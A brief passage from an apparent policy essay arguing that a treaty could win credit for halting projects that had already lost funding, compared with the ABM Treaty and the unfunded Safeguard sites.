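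It could also make a treaty easier to sign, because governments would be giving up projects that had already lost their funding. The treaty might then get credit for ending work that investors had already abandoned, much as the ABM Treaty gets credit for stopping Safeguard sites that the Senate had already refused to fund.
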